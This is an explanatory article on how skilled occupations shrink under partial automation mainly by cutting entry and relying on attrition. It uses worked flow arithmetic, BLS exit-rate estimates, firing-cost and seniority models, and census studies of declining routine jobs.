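# How skilled professions adjust to partial automation through reduced hiring and attrition rather than layoffs

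## How a profession can shrink without layoffs

Partial automation occurs when technology performs some of an occupation's tasks and people perform the rest. Many translators, for instance, now correct text that software has drafted. The occupation may then need fewer people for the same amount of work. Employers can dismiss staff, or they can hire fewer newcomers and leave posts empty when people resign or retire, so that the profession shrinks but hardly anyone in it loses a job. How far a profession can shrink this way depends largely on how quickly people leave voluntarily and how quickly the need for their labour falls.

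### Entry, attrition and layoffs

A separation is any end of a job, whether by resignation, retirement, dismissal or the expiry of a contract. Attrition covers departures the employer did not initiate, through resignation, retirement, death or a change of occupation. A layoff is a separation that the employer initiates because it needs less labour, so a dismissal for misconduct is not one. In research on job loss, displacement means losing a job because the employer abolished the position or closed down. Backfilling means hiring a replacement for someone who leaves. Entry is the flow of people into the profession, mostly the young and newly trained. Incumbents are the people already working in the profession when the technology arrives.

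The US Bureau of Labor Statistics sorts separations into quits, "layoffs and discharges", and a remainder. The second category includes people fired for cause as well as people whose work has disappeared, so it overstates layoffs in the sense used here. Even so, quits are more common. The bureau's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) reports 5.1 million separations in July 2026, including 3.1 million quits and 1.7 million layoffs and discharges.

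For a profession as a whole, the flows fit together as follows:

next year's workforce = this year's workforce + entry − attrition − layoffs

This holds by definition, provided that every term refers to the profession and not to a single employer. Someone who loses a job and finds another in the same profession does not reduce its size, so the last term counts only those who find no other job in it. *Occupational separations* (Wolf and Lockard, 2018) describes the version that the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses for its projections, in which the change in an occupation's employment equals the number of people who come in from other occupations and from outside the labour force, minus those who transfer to other occupations and those who stop working altogether. Entrants therefore include more than new graduates. A 40-year-old bookkeeper who retrains as a programmer also counts, and economists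 call such a move occupational switching.

Headcounts alone don't show most of this movement. Wolf and Lockard point out that an age group shrinks by 50 whether it gains 50 people and loses 100 or gains 150 and loses 200. A newcomer's prospects are very different in the two cases.

### How much labour the work requires

Consider a profession with 100,000 members. Each year 8% of them leave and an equal number enter, so its size is steady. New software then saves 30% of the labour that goes into each unit of output, whether the unit is a contract, a translated page or a tested program. If the profession produced exactly as much as before, it would need 70,000 people. But output also grows by 10%, and the requirement becomes

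100,000 × (1 − 0.30) × (1 + 0.10) = 77,000 people.

The calculation assumes that each member works as many hours as before; shorter hours could absorb some of the fall.

If each unit of output needs 30% less labour, output has to rise by about 43% (1/0.7 − 1), rather than 30%, before all 100,000 people have work again.

Some of that growth may come from the automation itself. When a service takes less labour, it becomes cheaper to provide, and if competition forces providers to pass the saving on, customers pay less and buy more. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. In the simplest case, labour is the only cost and the price falls by the full 30%. A company that must have its accounts audited once a year will not order a second audit just because audits are cheaper. If customers in general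 behave like that and buy only 10% more, the profession needs 77,000 people. If total spending stays the same, customers buy 43% more and employment does not change. If purchases double, perhaps because many small businesses can afford custom software for the first time, the profession needs 140,000 people. In this simple case, employment rises or falls with total spending on the service.

Real cases are usually less favourable to employment than that. If labour makes up half the cost, a 30% saving in labour lowers the price by only 15%, but purchases must still rise by 43% to keep everyone at work. Providers may also keep part of the saving as profit, in which case the price falls even less.

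The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the whole economy. Because the bureau assumes full employment, a uniform rise in productivity across industries would raise output in its projections but leave employment unchanged. An uneven rise could change the projections for particular industries, but the bureau has no data to estimate how uneven it would be. From 2025 to 2035, it projects that employment in computer and mathematical occupations will grow by 7.3%, largely because of the spread of digital tools and AI, while office and administrative support will lose 752,100 jobs, or 4.0%. These projections assume that technology progresses at its historical pace. The bureau acknowledges that its methods would be unlikely to give reasonable results if progress were much faster.

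### Five years or two

The profession in the example must now shrink from 100,000 people to 77,000, and whether it can do so without layoffs depends on how much time it has. Spread evenly over five years, the reduction is about 5.1% a year. Since 8% of the workforce leaves each year anyway, employers can achieve this without dismissing anyone by cutting the entry rate from 8% to about 2.9%, a drop of about 64%.

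| Year | Workforce at start | Leave | Enter | Workforce at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 8,000 | 2,907 | 94,907 |
| 2 | 94,907 | 7,593 | 2,759 | 90,073 |
| 3 | 90,073 | 7,206 | 2,619 | 85,486 |
| 4 | 85,486 | 6,839 | 2,485 | 81,132 |
| 5 | 81,132 | 6,491 | 2,359 | 77,000 |

Over the five years, about 13,100 people enter the profession, compared with 40,000 at the old rate. That is nearly 27,000 fewer entrants, which exceeds the 23,000 posts that disappear because a smaller profession also has fewer leavers to replace. By the fifth year, the number of people entering a year is 71% below its old level.

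Suppose the same reduction has to happen in two years. Employers stop hiring completely, and 8% of the workforce leaves each year as before, so it falls to 92,000 and then to 84,640. That is still 7,640 more than the work requires, so employers must lay off about one in eleven of the remaining members. A third year without hiring would have brought the workforce down to 77,869, so attrition alone could have achieved the reduction in slightly more than three years.

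Entry thus changes proportionally much more than employment does. In a profession that had been stable, the percentage cut in entry equals the yearly percentage fall in employment divided by the exit rate, the share of members who leave the profession each year. A 1% yearly fall in employment requires 12.5% fewer entrants if the exit rate is 8%, and 25% fewer if it is 4%. A small decline in total employment can look like a collapse to people finishing their training. In a profession that had been growing, entry can drop substantially before employment falls at all.

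The exit rate also limits how fast a profession can shrink without layoffs, because entry cannot go below zero. If *a* is the annual exit rate, the smallest workforce possible without layoffs after *T* years is the original workforce multiplied by (1 − *a*)^*T*. If employers need fewer people than that, they must either lay some off or keep more staff than they need.

Whether a profession resembles the five-year case or the two-year case depends on how fast employers adopt the technology, which is separate from how fast it improves. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, occupations have historically changed gradually because they combine many tasks and because employers and workers need time to fit new tools into their routines. That record points to attrition rather than layoffs, although it comes from earlier technologies.

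### Changing employer is not leaving the profession

This formula uses the rate at which people leave their occupation, which is easy to confuse with turnover, the rate at which they leave their employers. Company reports and labour market news usually give turnover, which is much higher. A nurse who moves from one hospital to another counts as a separation at the first and a hire at the second, but the number of nurses stays the same.

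The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Separations Methodology Frequently Asked Questions* reports that American employers recorded 66.1 million job separations in 2018, while the bureau estimated that 18.9 million people a year left their occupation. Employers made 68.9 million hires, compared with 19.7 million openings for people entering an occupation. The periods do not match exactly, but job separations outnumbered occupational ones by about three and a half to one.

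Turnover determines how fast a single firm can shrink without layoffs while other firms keep hiring. Suppose the 100,000 members of the example work in 100 firms of 1,000 people each, and 20% leave their employer every year, with 8% leaving the profession and 12% moving to another of the firms. A firm that stops hiring while the rest continue will have 800 people after a year. If all 100 firms stop at once, the people who would have moved between them have no vacancies to fill, so each firm loses only the 8% who leave the profession and ends the year with 920 people. A manager who has seen one department shrink without layoffs may therefore overestimate what attrition can achieve when every competitor has also stopped hiring.

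### Exit rates in three skilled occupations

Official projections provide real figures to replace the invented 8%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics defines an occupation's openings as its net change in employment plus the number of people who permanently leave it. Subtracting the yearly change from the yearly openings gives the number of leavers each year. Dividing that number by the average of employment at the start and end of the decade gives an exit rate. This follows the Bureau's method, which applies its transfer rates to the same average.

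The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators* profile projects growth from 73,900 jobs in 2025 to 75,400 in 2035, with about 6,000 openings a year. Growth accounts for only 150 of those openings, so the other 5,850 come from people leaving, an annual exit rate of 7.8% of the average workforce. The bureau's *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* profile projects growth from 1,905,400 jobs to 2,090,800 over the same period, with 106,100 openings a year, which gives an exit rate of about 4.4%. Its *Lawyers* profile, from the previous round of projections, shows 864,800 jobs in 2024 rising to 900,700 in 2034, with 31,500 openings a year and an exit rate of about 3.2%.

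The table applies the formula to each of them and, for comparison, to the invented profession. The last column shows how long each would take, with no hiring, to shrink by 23%, as in the worked example.

| Occupation | Exit rate per year | Largest fall in 2 years without layoffs | Largest fall in 5 years without layoffs | Years without hiring to fall 23% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 8.0% | 15.4% | 34.1% | 3.1 |
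| Interpreters and translators | 7.8% | 15.1% | 33.5% | 3.2 |
| Software developers and testers | 4.4% | 8.6% | 20.1% | 5.8 |
| Lawyers | 3.2% | 6.2% | 14.8% | 8.1 |

The example's five-year adjustment would work almost unchanged for translators, with entry cut by about 65%. It would not work for software developers or lawyers, because even after five years without any recruits there would be some 56,000 too many developers and around 70,000 too many lawyers. The 23% fall is hypothetical, since these projections have all three occupations growing. But entry would drop even if an occupation only stopped growing. About 18,500 of the 106,100 yearly openings for software developers and testers come from expansion, so without growth their intake would be 17% smaller, with no existing jobs lost.

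Why the rates differ is only partly clear. A separate Bureau of Labor Statistics article on occupational separations finds that age and educational attainment have the greatest impact on who leaves. Lawyers usually study full-time for seven years after high school, and one would expect people who have invested so much in one career to leave it less often. Older workers are more likely to stop working altogether but less likely to switch occupations, since their pay and seniority rest on experience that may count for little elsewhere. For that reason, the Bureau explains, occupations with many people near retirement do not consistently have the highest exit rates. A profession with an ageing workforce therefore cannot simply count on retirements to make it smaller.

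The rates are estimates and could be too high or too low. The bureau counts a change of occupation only when a worker moves from one of 22 broad groups to another, so a developer who becomes a data scientist is not counted as leaving. This lowers the measured exit rate. The bureau uses broad groups partly because data on detailed occupations are less reliable. Wolf and Lockard cite a comparison in which survey answers disagreed with employers' records about the detailed occupation 42.4% of the time, and about the broad group 19.0% of the time. The bureau also counts people who lost their jobs and then gave up the occupation, which raises the rate above pure attrition. The estimates also depend heavily on the method. Until the 2014–24 projections, the bureau inferred departures from the changing size of age groups, which gave an average of 23.5% over ten years for all occupations. Wolf and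 Lockard considered this implausibly low because it implied that a typical worker spends about 42 years in one occupation.

Self-employed workers, who make up 28% of interpreters and translators and 12% of lawyers, have no employer to lay them off or decline to replace them. A freelance translator whose clients turn to software gets fewer commissions and may stay in the occupation on a lower income for years before leaving.

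Still, most declining occupations are shrinking slowly compared with these exit rates. The projected loss of 4.0% in office and administrative support amounts to about 0.4% a year. In most declining occupations, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects more people to leave than jobs to disappear, which leaves some openings for newcomers. Openings vanish entirely only in rare cases where the decline is very rapid.

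### Exit rates fall when other jobs are scarce

The exit rate, assumed constant so far, in practice varies with the state of the labour market, because most people who resign have somewhere to go. A translator can become a teacher only if a school is hiring. When vacancies are few, people stay in their jobs, and some may postpone retirement if their savings or their partner's job look insecure. This is why the Bureau of Labor Statistics treats the quits rate as an indicator of workers' willingness or ability to leave their jobs.

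The American labour market of late 2026 fits this pattern. Marketplace's *Quits ticked up, but economists say it's still a terrible time* (2026) put the hiring rate at about its 2012 and 2013 level, with only a slight rise in quits in September. Vacancies have recovered somewhat since the winter. Irwin's *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (2026) reported that the share of posts that were open fell from a peak of 7.5% in March 2022 to 4% in December 2025, before rising to 4.6% in October 2026. Finance and professional services led the increase, but the hiring rate held steady, and an advertised post does not help anyone leave a job until an employer fills it.

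Published exit rates smooth out such periods because the bureau pools ten years of data, partly to reduce the influence of the business cycle, as Wolf and Lockard describe. In a weak market, the true rates are therefore probably lower than the 7.8%, 4.4% and 3.2% above. Automation can add to the problem if it reaches many occupations at once, because the fields people would otherwise have moved to are also hiring fewer people.

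Small changes in the exit rate make a large difference in this example. If the rate drops from 8% to 6%, the profession can still shrink to 77,000 in five years without layoffs, but entry has to fall by 89% instead of 64%. Under the two-year timetable, employers must lay off 11,360 people instead of 7,640. At an exit rate of 5%, even five years without hiring would leave 77,378 people, 378 more than the profession needs.

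## Why employers cut hiring before they cut staff

Attrition is slow, so employers who rely on it keep paying people whose work no longer covers their salaries, an expense that layoffs would end at once. Economists have several explanations for why employers often wait anyway. Each rests on different assumptions and can be tested against data on departures, pay or age.

### What it costs to dismiss someone

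Dismissing staff involves notice periods, severance pay and sometimes a legal dispute, while recruiting them involves advertising, selection and training. *Firing Costs and Labour Demand* (Bentolila and Bertola, 1990) models how a profit-maximising firm behaves when it faces such costs and cannot foresee demand. *Adjustment Costs, Uncertainty and Employment Inertia* (Bell, 1996) extends that model to allow for sudden jumps in demand.

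In both models, the firm estimates what its marginal worker, the one whose job adds least to revenue, will bring in, minus wages, over the time they are likely to stay. This sum is *V*, the hiring cost is *H* and the dismissal cost is *F*. The firm hires if *V* for one more worker exceeds *H*, and dismisses the marginal worker if their *V* falls below −*F*. If *V* is between −*F* and *H*, the firm does neither, and its workforce shrinks as people resign or retire.

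Suppose a worker costs $100,000 a year, hiring costs $20,000 and dismissal costs $50,000, or six months' pay. The last figure is realistic for some countries. An Italian law of 1990, as Pigini and Staffolani (2022), in *Firing Costs and Job Loss*, report, set severance at 2.5 to 6 months' pay for people with under ten years' service and 14 months' for those with more than twenty. Suppose also that 20% of the staff leave each year, as in the earlier example of 100 firms, so that a worker stays five years on average. Leaving interest aside:

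- A recruit is worth hiring only if they bring in at least $104,000 a year, because a surplus of $4,000 over five years just covers the hiring cost.
- A dismissal saves money only if the worker brings in less than $90,000 a year, because a loss of $10,000 over five years equals the cost of dismissal.

Now software lowers the marginal worker's contribution from $104,000 to $95,000. The firm stops hiring because a replacement would not repay the cost of recruitment. It doesn't dismiss anyone, because keeping the marginal worker costs $25,000 over five years, while dismissal costs $50,000. As people leave, the firm drops its least valuable work, the marginal contribution rises back to $104,000, and hiring resumes. If the software had lowered the contribution to $80,000, the firm would have dismissed people until the contribution rose to $90,000, then relied on attrition for the remaining reductions.

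Uncertainty widens this range. Take a worker who brings in $88,000 a year. If that is permanent, keeping them costs $60,000 over five years, and dismissal is cheaper. But suppose the firm will learn within a year whether the figure settles at $103,000 or at $73,000, with equal chances. The average is still $88,000. Waiting costs $12,000 in the first year, after which there is a 20% chance that the worker has already left. If they are still there, the firm either keeps someone who will yield a surplus of $15,000 or pays $50,000 to dismiss them. The expected cost of waiting is

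12,000 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 50,000 − 0.5 × 15,000) = $26,000,

about half the cost of dismissing the worker today. The same uncertainty discourages hiring. A recruit who will certainly bring in $106,000 a year is worth taking on. If the figure might instead become $121,000 or $91,000 after a year, hiring at once leaves the firm $24,000 worse off, on average, than waiting for the news.

Higher dismissal costs discourage both dismissals and hiring, but they discourage dismissals more. Bell simulated an increase in dismissal costs in an economy where they were low and demand was fairly predictable. The staffing level at which firms begin to dismiss people rose by 2.6%, while the level up to which they hire fell by only 0.5%. Where costs were already high and demand was less predictable, the dismissal level rose by 73.4% and the hiring level did not change. The effects differ because a firm that dismisses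 someone pays the cost now, whereas a firm that recruits may have to pay it years later, or never if the recruit resigns.

This theory may not suit automation. In Bell's model, good times tend to follow bad ones, so a firm has reason to keep its staff. An employer who believes that software has permanently taken over some of the work has less reason to do so. De Michelis, in *Sand in the Wheels of the Labor Market*, found that dismissal costs depress employment when demand is more likely to fall than to rise, because firms then see each recruit as someone they may soon have to dismiss. Employers who expect AI to improve every year are probably in that position, which gives them a stronger reason not to recruit.

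Bell's model also treats the quit rate as constant. In the numerical example, if every firm freezes hiring and departures drop from 20% to 8% a year, the average stay lengthens from 5 to 12.5 years. An annual loss of $4,000 is then enough to justify a dismissal, down from $10,000. A fall in quits is a realistic concern. *Labor Market Flows in the Cross Section and Over Time* (Davis, Faberman and Haltiwanger, 2011) found that quit rates fall in recessions, and fall most at shrinking employers.

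### Ports of entry and the protection of senior staff

Large organisations often fill senior posts from within. In 1971, Peter Doeringer and Michael Piore called such an organisation an internal labour market. *Ports and Ladders* (Osterman and Burton, 2005) summarises their account. Newcomers join at the bottom, through "ports of entry", and climb a ladder of jobs over their careers. The outside market influences pay at the ports, while pay further up depends more on custom and comparisons between colleagues. Experienced workers are willing to train newcomers because the ladder protects them from competition from below.

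In an organisation that promotes from within, cutting a post at any level reduces entry-level hiring, so hiring would fall even if technology replaced only senior work. When a senior manager at an accounting firm retires, the firm promotes a manager, then promotes someone into the manager's post, and eventually hires a graduate. If software lets the firm leave the senior post empty, it makes none of those promotions and doesn't hire the graduate.

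Employers also have reasons to keep staff who are already on the career ladder. Some of their skill is firm-specific, meaning that it is worth more to their present employer than to any other. They know its clients, systems and unwritten procedures. Dismissing them means losing that training, which is a cost to the employer even where the law requires no severance pay.

Employers also cut hiring first because of how pay develops over a career. In *Length of Service, Terminations and the Nature of the Employment Relationship*, Abraham and Medoff (1983) argued that many employees earn less than they contribute when new and more than they contribute later. People accept this only if they trust the firm not to dismiss them once they become expensive. Abraham and Medoff asked American firms that had made permanent layoffs whether they let senior employees go in place of junior ones.

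| Employees | Never | Only if the junior is worth significantly more | If the junior is worth more | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly, union | 84% | 14% | 3% | 73 |
| Hourly, non-union | 42% | 44% | 14% | 71 |
| Salaried, non-union | 24% | 57% | 19% | 21 |

The salaried group comes closest to a skilled profession, but 21 answers from the early 1980s are weak evidence. Fewer than 3% of salaried groups had a written rule making seniority the main factor in layoffs, so senior employees' protection rested mostly on custom. Skill alone does not seem to explain it. *Involuntary Terminations under Explicit and Implicit Employment Contracts*, which draws on a similar survey and one large company's personnel files, found that protection grew with seniority for most employees, although their net value to the firm did not.

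A seniority rule determines who is laid off first, not whether the firm lays anyone off. A firm whose senior staff earn more than they contribute would save the most by dismissing them. Abraham and Medoff suggested that such a firm might hold back to avoid unionisation, to protect the morale of the remaining staff, and to keep a reputation for fairness that attracts recruits. That reputation should matter less to a firm that plans to recruit almost no one.

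It is unclear how much of this applies to today's professions. Doeringer and Piore wrote about manual work in large and medium-sized firms. Osterman and Burton think the idea also fits white-collar work, but they cite a study of a bank in the 1980s that found clear job ladders and sheltered pay without well-defined ports of entry. They also note that researchers know little about small workplaces, though those with fewer than 100 employees provided 54.6% of American jobs in 1997.

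### What beginners know and what experts know

Costs and customs give employers reasons to keep existing staff whatever the technology does. Employers may also cut hiring first because software can replace beginners more easily than experienced workers. Codified knowledge, such as tax rules, programming syntax or standard contract clauses, can be written down. Tacit knowledge comes from practice and is hard to put into words, like a lawyer's sense of which clause the other side will fight over. New graduates have plenty of codified knowledge but little tacit knowledge. If software learns mainly from written material, it can substitute for what they offer. It may also make experienced staff more valuable, since someone has to judge its output.

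This explanation does not depend on severance pay, seniority rules or job ladders. If it is right, employers who can dismiss people freely should also cut junior posts, and the cuts should affect juniors already employed as well as applicants. Experienced workers' pay should rise relative to beginners' pay. The age gap should be widest where the software performs beginners' tasks, and absent where it performs mostly senior work.

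The argument based on codified and tacit knowledge assumes that the software replaces beginners instead of making them more productive. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a tool that raises the productivity of less experienced workers can preserve entry-level jobs. If a graduate with an AI assistant can do work that used to take five years' experience, an employer may save more by doing without the experienced worker. Which age group loses therefore depends on whether the tool can do a beginner's work alone or lets a beginner do an expert's work.

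### Pay that does not fall

These changes in headcount would all be smaller if pay were flexible. In the example above, the worker whose contribution fell to $95,000 would be worth replacing at a salary of $91,000. Bell's model holds the wage constant, which rules this out, and pay is often similarly rigid in practice. Osterman and Burton describe how employees come to expect customary pay differences and can defend them, even without a union, by putting in less effort. Unions defend pay more directly. Abraham and Medoff observed that in mild recessions American unions preferred temporary layoffs to lower wages, and became more willing to discuss pay cuts only when senior members' jobs were at risk.

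Rigid pay can explain why employment falls, but explaining why employers prefer a hiring freeze to layoffs also requires dismissal costs or seniority. Pay is also not equally rigid for everyone. If the market influences starting salaries, as Doeringer and Piore thought, employers could offer recruits less and keep hiring. A collapse in hiring despite falling starting salaries would therefore be evidence against rigid pay as the cause. With 3% inflation, a pay freeze lowers real pay by about 14% over five years, so employers who can adjust slowly have an alternative to reducing headcount that employers under sudden pressure lack.

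### When the young choose other careers

Entry can also fall because young people stay away. Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024), in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, built a model in which workers decide where to go. It has two kinds of work, one of which a new technology makes more productive. People differ in how well their skills suit each kind, and each generation chooses its skills when it enters working life. Close to the starting point, the choices of any generation follow a simple rule, with all quantities as percentage changes:

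labour supplied to the improved work, relative to the other = η × relative wage today + ψ × value of relative wages over the career, as seen at entry

The first term applies to everyone, including incumbents. The coefficient η measures how readily people move when pay changes. It is low when skill specificity is strong, meaning the improved work requires very different skills from other work. The second term is fixed when a generation starts work, so only people who enter after the innovation can respond through it.

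When η is low, few incumbents move when the technology arrives. The improved work becomes scarce and its relative wage jumps and stays high for years, so newcomers have a strong incentive to train for it. Employment then shifts only as newcomers replace retiring workers, and the relative wage slowly declines but stays above its original level. When η is high, incumbents move at once, relative wages hardly change, and the young have no special reason to choose differently from the old.

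Adão and colleagues used American census data on men aged 16 to 64 to compare the arrival of manufacturing innovations such as electricity and the assembly line in the early twentieth century with the spread of information and communication technology from 1980. They measured each occupation's exposure to the new technology by the industries that employed its members, then tracked employment over about forty years.

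| | Manufacturing, 1900–1940 | Information technology, 1980–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra employment growth in an occupation one standard deviation more exposed | About a fifth | About a tenth |
| When employment shifted | By 1920 | After 2000 |
| Relative wages | Little change up to 1930 | Rose quickly in the 1980s, then drifted back |
| Response of workers aged 16–29 compared with those aged 30–64 | 21% larger | 124% larger |

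In the information technology episode, the response of older workers was too small to distinguish from zero. Adão and colleagues attribute the contrast with the earlier episode to skills. They compared occupations by their mix of manual, routine and cognitive tasks and found that computer-intensive occupations differed more from the rest of the economy than manufacturing occupations had. Their model closely reproduces the information technology episode when η is set to zero. In that case, generations already working when the technology arrived can expect to miss half of the total adjustment, compared with about a quarter when η is 3.

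Adão and colleagues also considered rival explanations. Slow diffusion of computers would have delayed the rise in both wages and employment, but wages rose decades before employment. The idea that the technology simply favoured the young is hard to reconcile with German survey data, in which older and younger people in similarly exposed occupations reported similar use of computers and the internet. The measure of skill distance is cruder, because no comprehensive task data exist for 1900 and they had to apply later ratings. They acknowledge they cannot show that skill distance accounts for the whole difference in η.

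Their data concern occupations that technology expanded, so applying the result to a shrinking profession requires a further inference. If its members' skills are of little use in growing fields, few will leave voluntarily, and the profession will shrink almost entirely because newcomers choose other work.

The model could imply either a fast or a slow transition to AI. In *Skill Specificity and the Pace of Technological Change* (2025), the same three economists suggest that people may find language models relatively easy to use with their existing skills, which would make the transition faster than the one to computers. More advanced applications might require specialised skills and again leave the adjustment to new generations of workers.

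### Telling the explanations apart

To help distinguish between these explanations, researchers can look at who leaves and how, what happens to pay, which age groups are affected, and whether the pattern differs between countries with strong and weak dismissal protection.

| Explanation | Separations | Pay | Age profile | Strong dismissal protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal costs | Few layoffs unless the value of the work falls sharply | No clear prediction | Fewer young people, since most recruits are young | Fewer layoffs, more reliance on reduced hiring |
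| Job ladders and seniority | Any layoffs fall on recent recruits | Senior pay sheltered, starting pay less so | Fewer young people, whichever level the software affects | Not essential to the pattern |
| Codified knowledge | Juniors already employed also lose jobs | Experienced staff gain relative to beginners | Fewer young people only where software does beginners' tasks | Not essential to the pattern |
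| Rigid pay | Layoffs or reduced hiring | Steady while employment falls | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Young people's choices | No rise in layoffs | Falls relative to growing fields, then partly recovers | The young go elsewhere and the old stay | Not essential to the pattern |

A shortage of young workers appears in four of the five rows, so it does little on its own to identify the cause, and total employment is even less useful. Meng and Chen stress that a hiring freeze, unfilled vacancies and the early departure of recent recruits can all produce the same headcount. They conclude that only employers' own records of recruitment, replacement and separation can distinguish between these causes.

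Several pieces of evidence together distinguish these explanations better than one. If hiring falls but current juniors are as secure as before, dismissal costs or a job ladder look more likely than the replacement of codified knowledge. If entry-level hiring falls just as much in occupations where software does mainly senior work, the job ladder looks more likely. Many applicants should compete for the few vacancies if employers have cut hiring, but vacancies should be hard to fill if young people have lost interest. More than one explanation can also apply at once. A firm might no longer need beginners' knowledge but, because dismissal is expensive, respond only by not replacing the juniors who leave.

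Comparing France with the United States once seemed to support the view that employers cut hiring first because dismissing staff is expensive. Abowd, Corbel and Kramarz (1999), in *The Entry And Exit Of Workers And The Growth Of Employment*, found that French establishments changed size mainly by varying hiring, with little change in separation rates. For each job that disappeared in a year, they hired one person and lost two. In the United States, where dismissal is easier, shrinking establishments rely much more on increasing separations.

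Later studies weaken that conclusion. Germany also protects employees against dismissal, and Bellmann, Gerner and Upward (2011) found much less hiring and separation there than in the United States. Yet when German establishments grew or shrank between 1993 and 2009, their hiring and separations changed in much the same way as those of American establishments. *Are worker flows in France and the US so different?* used newer and more complete French data and looked separately at open-ended contracts, which dismissal law protects most. The pattern for those contracts was also very close to the American one.

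Short-term contracts may explain part of the earlier French result. They accounted for two-thirds of the hiring that Abowd and colleagues observed, and more than half of all separations occurred when these contracts expired. In a model by Costain, Jimeno and Thomas (2010), a job must be more productive for a firm to make a temporary worker permanent than to hire them in the first place, and the gap depends on dismissal costs. Strong protection for permanent staff can therefore leave young people in temporary jobs that end when the contract expires, without a layoff or a resignation.

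## Census evidence: ageing occupations and the telephone operators

A profession that shrinks by hiring less should also grow older. In the earlier example, employers reduce a workforce from 100,000 to 77,000 over five years by hiring fewer people. If the 8% who leave each year are a cross-section of the workforce, members' average time in the profession rises from 11.5 to 14.4 years. If employers instead kept recruiting at the old rate and laid people off at random, the average would fall slightly to 11.3 years. Censuses record age and occupation for the whole population, so economists can check which pattern shrinking occupations followed before generative AI.

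### Shrinking occupations grow older

Autor and Dorn (2009), in *This Job is "Getting Old"*, tested whether declining occupations age in the United States. They expected so because experienced workers would lose the value of their skills by leaving, while young people would have little reason to enter and employers would recruit fewer of them. They used the censuses of 1980, 1990 and 2000 and a large official survey from 2005, and sorted workers aged 16 to 64 into 330 occupations.

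The average worker was 3.3 years older in 2005 than in 1980 because the baby-boom generation had aged. For each percentage point of total employment that an occupation lost, the average age of its workers rose by a further 0.78 years. The share under 30 fell by an extra 2.7 percentage points, and the shares aged 30 to 54 and 55 to 64 rose by 2.0 and 0.7 points.

A percentage point is a very large loss for one occupation, since the 330 occupations average only 0.3% of all jobs each. At the same ratio, an average-sized occupation that lost half its share would age by only six weeks more than the rest. Large occupations dominate the estimate, so it is a poor guide to how much a small profession ages. The estimate also measures relative decline, so an occupation that grew more slowly than the workforce counts as shrinking even if its headcount rose.

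Autor and Dorn also looked at routine work, tasks that follow precise, well-understood procedures, which makes them easier to program. They took their ratings of how routine each occupation was from job descriptions that the Department of Labor published in 1977, before computers had spread through offices. Six of the ten most routine occupations were clerical or accounting jobs. Occupations one standard deviation more routine than average aged about half a year more than the others. Automation is only one possible reason, because companies could also move routine work abroad.

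An ageing workforce is evidence against layoffs at random, but not against layoffs of the most recent recruits, which also raise the average age.

### Older college workers in lower-paid jobs

Autor and Dorn then asked where people worked once routine jobs had gone. Their data did not follow individuals, so they compared 722 commuting zones, groups of counties that share a local labour market. Zones with many routine jobs at the start of a decade were more exposed to the loss of those jobs, while national trends affected all zones. The comparison isolates the effect of losing routine work if the zones would otherwise have developed alike.

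The table covers workers with at least a year of college. It shows the extra change per decade, in percentage points of each age group's employment, in a zone that began with ten percentage points more routine employment than another zone.

| Age | Routine jobs | Higher-paid non-routine jobs | Lower-paid non-routine jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–29 | −1.8 | +1.5 | +0.3 |
| 30–54 | −1.1 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
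| 55–64 | −1.2 | −0.3 | +1.5 |

The three changes of 0.3 points are too small to distinguish from zero. Young college workers therefore shifted almost entirely into better-paid occupations, and the oldest into service and manual jobs that paid about 25% less per hour than routine work. But people aged 55 to 64 in one census were 45 to 54 in the one before, so each row compares different generations. Some bookkeepers may have moved into lower-paid work late in their careers, or each generation may have reached its late fifties with more members than the last who had been in low-paid work for years.

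### Who stopped entering routine jobs

The US Current Population Survey covers far fewer people than a census, but it is monthly and returns to the same homes for several months. Economists can therefore see whether a group shrinks because fewer people join it or because more people leave. In *The Micro and Macro of Disappearing Routine Jobs*, Cortes, Jaimovich and colleagues (2014) used the survey to estimate how often people moved between types of occupation, unemployment and being outside the labour force from 1976 to 2012. They then calculated how the size of these groups would have changed if selected rates had stayed at their levels from before routine jobs began to decline.

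The share of people aged 16 to 75 in routine employment fell from a peak of 36.1% to 27.0% at the end of 2012. The table shows how much of the fall disappears in each recalculation.

| Rate held at its earlier level | Fall avoided by 2007 | Fall avoided by 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed people entering routine jobs | 17% | 37% |
| People outside the labour force entering routine jobs | 5% | 29% |
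| Routine workers leaving the labour force | 12% | 0% |
| All three | 34% | 64% |

The rate at which routine workers became unemployed made essentially no difference to the decline. In a VoxEU summary, the same economists concluded that changes in resignations and dismissals explained very little of it, and that entry fell most among people aged 16 to 34.

This is more direct evidence of reduced hiring than occupational ageing is, but it has two weaknesses. Much of the effect dates from after the 2008 financial crisis, when employers were hiring less in general, although the chance of returning to work fell much less for unemployed people from non-routine occupations. The calculations also leave out direct moves between jobs, because the survey measured these badly before 1994.

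Some of the missing entrants were experienced workers. About half the effect of lower entry from unemployment came from people whose last job had been routine and who could not get another. For unemployed office and sales workers, the monthly chance of returning to that kind of work fell from 15.8% in the expansion of the 1980s to 7.9% in 2009–12. Layoffs could do more damage without becoming more common, because people who lost their jobs found it harder to return to their occupation.

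Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu (2016), in *Disappearing Routine Jobs*, divided the population aged 20 to 64 into 24 groups by age, sex and education to find out who was leaving or no longer entering routine work. Routine employment could fall because the groups that usually did it became smaller, or because people within a group became less likely to do it. The share of the population in office and sales work fell from 19.6% in 1989 to 16.1% in 2014, entirely for the second reason. Women under 50 with a high school diploma or some college, but no degree, accounted for 62% of that change.

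Among women in their twenties with some college, the share in office and sales jobs fell from 37% to 24%. The share in service work rose by 10 percentage points and the share without a job by 8, while the share in professional and managerial work fell by 4. These figures are much bleaker than those in Autor and Dorn's table, which counts only people with jobs and combines graduates with those who left college early. Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu also built a model of the labour market, in which advances in automation alone explained a relatively small part of these shifts.

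### When older workers retire later

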